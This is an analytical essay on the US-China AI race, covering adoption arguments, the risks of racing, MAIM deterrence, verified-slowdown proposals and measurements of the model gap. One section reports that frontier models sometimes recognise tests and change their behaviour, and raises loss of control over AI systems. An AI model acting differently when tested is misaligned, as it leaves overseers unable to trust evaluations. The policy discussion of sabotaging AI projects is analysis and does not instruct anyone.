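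Local governments in China drive much of the adoption. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard describes research by Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen in which Beijing sets a goal and local officials turn it into mandates and funding. In one of their cases, the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan (roughly $28 million) in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into the local car industry's supply chains.

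Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He thinks China is running several races at once. Its laboratories have to compete on efficiency, so they build models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text and store the parameters at lower precision to save memory. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

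Chinese companies also compete for users, largely by publishing the weights of their models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A third race is to put AI into physical machines, where China can draw on its suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric cars. The robot maker Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The fourth is to become self-sufficient in chips. Nvidia had 90 percent or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but domestic firms had nearly 41 percent in 2025. Chan, like Ding, warns that US export controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

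In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan grants that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI. But he worries that Americans are putting so much money into data centres that their whole economy becomes a "giant, risky bet on AGI".

### One theory and two forecasts

Others who stress adoption go further than Chan and expect China to benefit most. CSIS quotes Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asking whether the United States is racing towards the wrong finish line. TIME compares China's prospects to America's when it overtook Britain and Germany, the same history Ding relies on. An opinion piece in The Asset argues that by focusing on models and chips, America could lose the more important contest to build AI into infrastructure.

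Ding, by contrast, thinks the United States is well placed to win what he calls a diffusion marathon if it does not damage its own supply of talent, for instance by turning away Chinese students. He told the South China Morning Post that the Trump administration's attention to adoption was like treating a sprained ankle while the patient bled to death.

The forecasts differ because each side counts different things. People who expect China to win look at factories, robots and government targets. Ding looks at how many ordinary firms use digital tools and how many places can train someone to install them. By his standard, a country full of robots could still resemble Japan in 1990, superb in a few industries and slow in the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because manufacturing is a much larger part of China's economy than of America's, so success there would count for more. But humanoid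 robots are still far from fully autonomous, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, and their cost would have to fall by at least half for them to be commercially viable. CSIS found that surveys of AI use contradict one another, so they do not settle the dispute.

Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China's plan to spread AI rapidly could produce huge growth but also accelerate social unrest. Beijing seems to have judged that the growth is worth the risk to jobs.

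### If AI does the adopting

Businesses may be able to use AI itself for much of the work of adopting it, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. Wei and Solingen ask whether this makes AI unlike every earlier general-purpose technology, and a reader of Ding's newsletter complained that Ding had given the possibility of self-improving AI only one sentence. Microsoft already calls AI the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology in history, but its claim is about how many people use AI, which is much easier to change than how a company works.

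How much a lead in models matters depends on how quickly the leader adopts them. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and takes 20 years to spread its models through its economy. A follower that starts eight months later will finish first if it needs just over 3 percent less time, so almost any advantage in adoption outweighs the lead. If AI shortens the leader's 20 years to two, the follower needs to take over a third less time to finish first. The eight-month lead then matters ten times as much, even though rivals copy models just as quickly as before.

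Ding answers with an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand but still had to change how they worked. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code the AI had written, and their main job became designing the environment for AI agents and building ways to check on them. Ding argues that if three specialists at a leading AI company needed such adjustments, a whole economy or army will need a great many, and these will take time.

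It's a good example of why adoption is not automatic, but weak evidence that adoption will take decades. The engineers reorganised while building the product. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from old ones that won't change. But a hospital or a ministry, unlike a software team, can't change its methods without dealing with regulators, unions and people who could be hurt if something goes wrong. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how much of that work AI can speed up.

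Ding also leaves open what happens to his measure of skill if AI can do engineers' work competently. China's labour ministry has reported a shortage of five million AI workers, which would have been a serious handicap in his historical cases. If AI agents can do those jobs, China could fill much of the gap with models, including ones copied from American laboratories. It would then need enough chips to run them, and the country with the most compute would have an advantage in adoption as well as in research.

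## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Most critics of the race start from the strongest version of the compounding view, in which the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. They argue that a race to build it would probably leave even the winner worse off, so they do not need to show that leads are short or that adoption matters more than invention. If AI advances gradually and spreads widely, both their case and the case for racing are weaker.

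### How talk of a race can start one

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this as one sign that Washington believes it is in a race, though Beijing may not have joined it. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In public, at least, China does not obviously talk or act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied the rhetoric of the race and concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

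The belief that a rival is racing can cause the rival to race. Suppose American officials think, without evidence, that China is racing, so they tighten chip controls, fund a crash programme and drop safety rules. Officials in Beijing conclude from these measures that the United States is seeking dominance, and they start a crash programme of their own, which gives the Americans evidence for their original belief. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can arise without bad faith on either side.

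Some of those who spread the story had a financial interest in it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Palantir and Scale AI pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The contracts are a reason to check the warnings, though they don't show that the warnings were false.

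The evidence that China is not racing is too weak to support the argument. Xi has told his Politburo to "win superiority" in AI, and the new five-year plan mentions exploring AGI. Neither contradicts Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which is about superintelligence rather than AI leadership in general. But a government racing in secret would also say little in public. American policy is no clearer, since Washington has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government bent on winning would be unlikely to do.

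Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, by contrast considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. He thinks other countries would be mistaken to join the race, because they can get good enough AI without building frontier models. His evidence is that open-weight models have repeatedly closed most of the gap to the frontier within months. If that continues, it is hard to see why the contest between the two leaders would be winner-takes-all.

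### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions behind the case for racing and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to improve suddenly, because rivals could match gradual progress, and be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

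China and Russia are currently protected from the United States by their nuclear weapons, because an American attack would put American cities at risk. A government that expected a rival's AI project to end this protection for good might prefer to strike before the project was finished. It could hack or bomb data centres and chip factories, or even use small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. In one war game about an AI race, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

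Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and there would be no reason to race them. Second, the United States might hide the project, but satellites, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Third, its rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

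Espionage makes the problem worse. If China can steal American research, the race speeds up China's programme, but security good enough to prevent theft gives China more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues take the danger of war seriously but give reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. An attack might not destroy the programme, and neither nuclear power would lightly go to war over what looks like harmless computing. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Even if Fearon is right, that government would only need to believe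 its nuclear deterrent was in danger.

The argument relies on borrowed premises, so it works only against people who accept them, such as Aschenbrenner. It doesn't work against Ding, who expects AI to change national power over decades, or against an official who simply wants American companies to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

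### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 to use the threat of attack to create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the victim to strike back. Under MAIM, a country that tries to build superintelligence expects its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

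*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such attacks in order of escalation, from hacking and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It cites the US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy targets because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

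A saboteur first has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold explains why this is difficult in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms leave fewer traces, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in Washington. Spies would also have many targets to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent who reports on a rival's progress could also steal its methods.

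Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. Each side would know that the other faced the same uncertainty, which would add to the pressure to strike first.

The threat also needs a threshold, and Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that the step from there to superintelligence could take days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that according to most forecasts it would take months to years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack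 on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit.

The grid is a convenient example because everyone notices a blackout. The move to fully autonomous research may have no moment that obvious. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, while people still choose most of the research directions. A foreign intelligence service would have to detect when the research no longer depended on those people, and Anthropic itself might not be sure when that happened.

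Even a well-understood threat to destroy a country's AI project may fail to deter it. Iskander Rehman and other researchers at RAND, an American think tank, point out that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that kept going would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

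In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get far enough ahead to justify sabotage, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn those months into an overwhelming lead. The dispute over sabotage therefore depends partly on whether a lead compounds.

Hendrycks and Khoja make the fair general point that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want governments to agree on escalation ladders, keep talking about thresholds and let each other verify what the data centres are doing. This might well be safer than unplanned attacks. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to win the race, since MAIM succeeds only if nobody gets superintelligence alone.

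### The winner may not control what it wins

A country could win the race and avoid a war but still lose control of its own AI systems. Developers train these systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward depends on what a system does, not why, so systems with very different goals can behave identically during training. Some frontier models can now often recognise a test and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so good test results do not prove that a system has the goals its developers intended. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a graver risk than the other two they identify, defeat by a rival and war.

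Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing imply a greater risk of losing control of superintelligence, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to check whether the old methods of control still worked. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety research, an effect that game theorists have modelled.

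Expert opinion gives more reason for concern than for confidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers what would follow if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Thirty-eight percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or higher. These answers are guesses about a technology that nobody has built, but few governments would approve a new kind of power station if as many experts saw that much risk of catastrophe in it.

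Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could threaten the democracy that advocates of racing usually want to protect from an authoritarian China. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, and that a fast, secret project would leave the public no say.

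Aschenbrenner thinks safety is a reason to race, because a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some months to do extra work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan works only if China stands by while the lead grows and Washington then uses the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. If the follower were only a few months behind, each month of delay would also use up much of the lead.

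### Plans for a verified slowdown

Katzke and Futerman think governments can escape because the race is a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back than race, provided the other does too. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, which for either country come to:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so even quite poor inspections could be enough to justify it.

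The result depends on the score given to each outcome. If a government considers being left behind a catastrophe, scored at −20 instead of 0, it needs to be over 72 percent sure that the other side will hold back. If it values winning alone at 11, more than mutual restraint, it will race whatever it expects its rival to do, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement therefore depends on persuading leaders that winning alone would be bad for them, as well as on catching cheats. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also see self-interest as a possible route to a moratorium.

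*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes an agreement of this kind in detail. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen said development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

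Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained its principles in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The two countries would ban runaway automated research and make developers publish how they train their models. Other companies and countries could then catch up, so none would control the most powerful AI alone. The last principle is to keep the progress made under the deal reversible. The world's supply of chips keeps growing during a pause, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. To prevent this, the parties would destroy the data centres built since the agreement.

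Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who has recommended grants for work on the necessary technology, says verification would start with each country moving almost all its AI chips to licensed sites. The other country's auditors could inspect these sites and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years to develop. More auditors would track new chips as they left the factories. The plan aims to cover at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. If China has ten percent of the world's compute and US firms have 70 percent, as Foreign Affairs reported, the remaining 1.5 percent of China's chips would provide less than a four-hundredth of the US firms' compute.

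Plan A still allows extraordinary change. It describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and an America where only 8 percent of people have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a much stricter halt that could last decades. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and groups of more than 16 top-end chips outside monitored sites. They admit that this would mean forgoing useful AI, risking the exposure of secrets and giving up the American lead.

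Arms control often fails because inspectors see either too little to establish trust or so much that they threaten a country's security. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to inspect than most technologies, since a project to build it would be distinct from ordinary civilian AI. That looks less convincing in late 2026, when companies use the models they sell to develop the next ones. Counting chips may also work less well over time. Kaplan says better algorithms have dominated recent progress, which suggests that a hidden project could do more each year with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well, though research ideas are far harder to inspect than data centres.

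### Whether a lead helps or hinders a deal

Supporters of racing reply that restraint without verification rewards the less careful side. Most people who want a slowdown agree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns of "a substantial risk of defection" and says goodwill cannot replace checks. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

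Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If rivals mostly copy, as believers in diffusion say, the leader loses less by pausing than it seems. But a pause would still use up the lead, because the follower has months of existing advances left to copy.

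Anthropic claims that a large lead would improve the terms of any agreement, and Aschenbrenner also wants Washington to negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. A country two years ahead could pause for a year without falling behind, and it could offer technology in exchange for inspections. But the same lead gives its rival more reason to attack and gives the leader less reason to sign. Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect agreement to come when each side can see and disable the other's projects.

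Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* shows how hard it would be to find terms both governments could accept. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be most likely to refuse. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Plan A seems to take this problem into account, since it puts the chance of the plan or something like it happening at only 5 to 20 percent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

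His model for carrying it out is the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly while Moscow spied on the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact. Existing unofficial talks are much less ambitious. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, and each side has produced three reports on terminology. The reports may help future negotiators understand one another, but neither institution can open a data centre to foreign inspectors.

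## How large the lead in AI models is and how long it lasts

Measurements of the American lead in AI models from 2026 range from under two months to about eight. Scher and colleagues expect China to need six months to catch up, which is a reasonable guess given that range. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be longer than any that researchers have measured in the past two years. Much of the disagreement about the size of the lead comes from differences in how researchers measure it.

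### Counting back to an equal model

The usual way to measure a lead in months is to find how long ago the leader's best model was only as good as the follower's best is now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and counts back to the last time the best American model was no better, ignoring differences of less than a point.

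By this method, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The average therefore partly reflects how late Chinese companies started. But the gap remained in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

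In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret, by only four months on average since January. This roughly compares China with the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones do not. Epoch used an easier standard for catching up, so the result doesn't show that the gap had nearly halved. It resampled its benchmark data many times and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model must actually have the higher score, the lag is six months.

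Epoch AI's scores also suggest a longer lag. The open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159, and that range equals about nine months of progress.

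### Public and private tests

According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed itself to them before it saw the results. It treated the models like students sitting an exam. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

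p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so it has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the scores, then looked for the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, was far ahead: on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, it should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

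CAISI kept two of the nine benchmarks out of developers' reach as far as possible, and V4 Pro was much further behind on these than on most of the public ones:

| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (a mathematics contest) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
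| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

One explanation is that developers train their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more than others. Another is that many public tests have become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. V4 Pro also scored only 32 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5, on a hard hacking test that CAISI built from public challenges, so the secrecy of tests is probably not the whole explanation.

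CAISI has also reported narrower gaps, even though it belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls and might welcome evidence of a wide one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking, the lag was about four months.

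### Why a gap of 3 percent means little

The best-known evidence that the gap has almost disappeared comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7 percent on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Claude had 1,503 points, so its lead was about 40 points. On the usual scale for such leaderboards, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred, and a 40-point lead means voters would prefer Claude about 56 percent of the time.

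That is a small advantage, but the percentage is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. Voters also ask many everyday questions that older models already answer well, so the leaderboard is a fair guide to what customers will notice but a poor guide to which country's models could automate AI research.

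Other percentages are just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 percent. The fall is evidence that Chinese models are getting closer on these tests, but a few percentage points could take a month or a year to make up.

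### Kimi K3 and its successors

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, by far the most of any open-weight model yet. Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming website interfaces (*China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

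How far China trails depends on the index. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that Moonshot's K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself chose, 20 also test programming or agent tasks, and none, in the blogger's judgement, tests serious mathematics. K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

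The direction of the gap also depends on the index. If current trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. The ECI is probably the better guide to general ability, because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is and relies less on hand-chosen weights. The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* notes that K3's preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. This suggests steady progress rather than a sudden leap.

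K3 was weaker at hacking. In an earlier analysis, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. K3 fitted this pattern and remained well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi model in October but deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A low hacking score for that model would therefore be a poor measure of Moonshot's technical level. Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Later that month, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times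 its size.

Estimates of the gap vary. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, takes its figure from a Mozilla report. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag could grow to up to nine months.

### Models the public cannot see

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though this may not have been the final version. Anthropic launched it for selected organisations on 7 April, and in June released Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model of this level about three and a half months before the public did.

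Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so only the difference in how long each side waits before release affects the gap. If American companies wait three and a half months and Chinese companies wait one, a five-month gap between public models becomes seven and a half months when unreleased models are included. The Chinese figure is a guess, but scaling01 thinks American companies do much more safety testing before release, which would lengthen their wait. The blogger also suspects that American companies are holding back their strongest models because the law on models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities is unclear.

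The larger, hidden gap matters most if AI can automate AI research, because a company can use its unreleased models to do that research. The public gap is what matters to ordinary businesses choosing what to buy.

Counting back from the follower's best model also doesn't measure how long the follower will need to match the leader's. scaling01 projects that the Chinese trend on the ECI will reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch, with a 90 percent band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. This forecast is less certain than a measurement, but a government trying to use its lead needs to know how long the follower will take to match its best model.

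### What a few months are worth

A lag of a few months is a larger gap in capability when AI improves quickly. Researchers often measure this improvement by how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If that length doubles every d months, a leader that is L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower can.

In July, scaling01 put the doubling time for software tasks at about four months. A seven-month lag then gives a ratio of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. If the leader's model can do a task that takes a programmer 20 hours, the follower's can do one that takes about six. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace suggests that the doubling time may now be shorter, at least at that company, so the last column shows what would follow if it fell to two months:

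| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Ratio if task length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | Epoch, open-weight against closed models | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | Epoch, Chinese average for 2023–25 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 8 months | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | Lower end of Anthropic's hoped-for lead | 8 | 64 |

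The ratio does not measure economic or military value. A company with the weaker model can often complete a long task by splitting it into shorter ones and having people check each step, though this takes time and money. The difference matters much more for tasks that are hard to split, which may include some research.

### Compute, copying and talent

American firms have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, yet their lead in models is only a matter of months, partly because matching an old frontier model takes much less compute than building it did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored within two points of it. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

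A chip shortage causes more trouble once people want to use a model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Publishing the weights partly gets around the shortage by moving some of that demand onto other organisations' chips, but it does not give Moonshot more chips for its own experiments.

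Huawei makes China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, and its problem is increasingly making enough of them. *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a rough calculation that training a model with two trillion parameters would take 60,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips or 30,000 from the newer Ascend 950 series, compared with about 30,000 of Nvidia's H200s or 15,000 of its more advanced B200s. On these figures, a chip from Huawei's newer series is about level with an H200. But the total computing performance of the chips Huawei makes is still only a few percent of Nvidia's.

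Distillation also keeps the gap small. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, or on the grades the stronger model gives its work. scaling01 notes that since the autumn of 2025, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that following is easier than leading. K3's weakness in hacking may also be a sign of distillation, because American companies restrict their models' help with attacks, so a developer copying those models would learn less about hacking.

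The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* says distillation from Claude was clearly part of the success of Moonshot's K3 but "nothing close to the whole story". Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributed.

Published research probably explains little of the current gap. Chinese researchers wrote 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Caixin's summary of the Stanford index. American companies keep their training code and data secret, so Americans can study China's best methods more easily than Chinese researchers can study America's.

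Talent could matter more in the long run. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in 2025 alone. Such a fall takes years to affect models, so it doesn't explain today's gap, but it could weaken the American lead later.

### Whether export controls widen the gap

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, yet the gap is smaller now than in early 2024. This suggests the controls may not be working but does not prove that they failed, since the gap might have been even smaller without them. Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting restricted Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

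Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has restricted this by requiring licences for large amounts of such computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. The US government was pressing suppliers before the rule took effect. In early November, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under American pressure.

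Slower releases would increase a company's average lag. The lag is smallest on the day the company releases a model and then grows by a month every month until the next release, so an interval of T months between releases adds T/2 months to the average. If Moonshot is five months behind on each release day, its average lag is eight months with releases every six months and 11 months with releases once a year. The national gap would grow by less, because other Chinese companies release models in between. But the rule affects them too, and a company with less compute might also be further behind on release day.

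Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. So if Chinese progress slows in the coming months, it will be unclear how much of the slowdown is due to chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* also treats the two measures as joint pressure on Chinese firms.

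Shan and Patel, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that Huawei needs a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, and that DeepSeek has good models but cannot buy enough compute. The controls have also brought the two companies together. DeepSeek's engineers have been writing software for Huawei's chips, which will make those chips more useful to other customers. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

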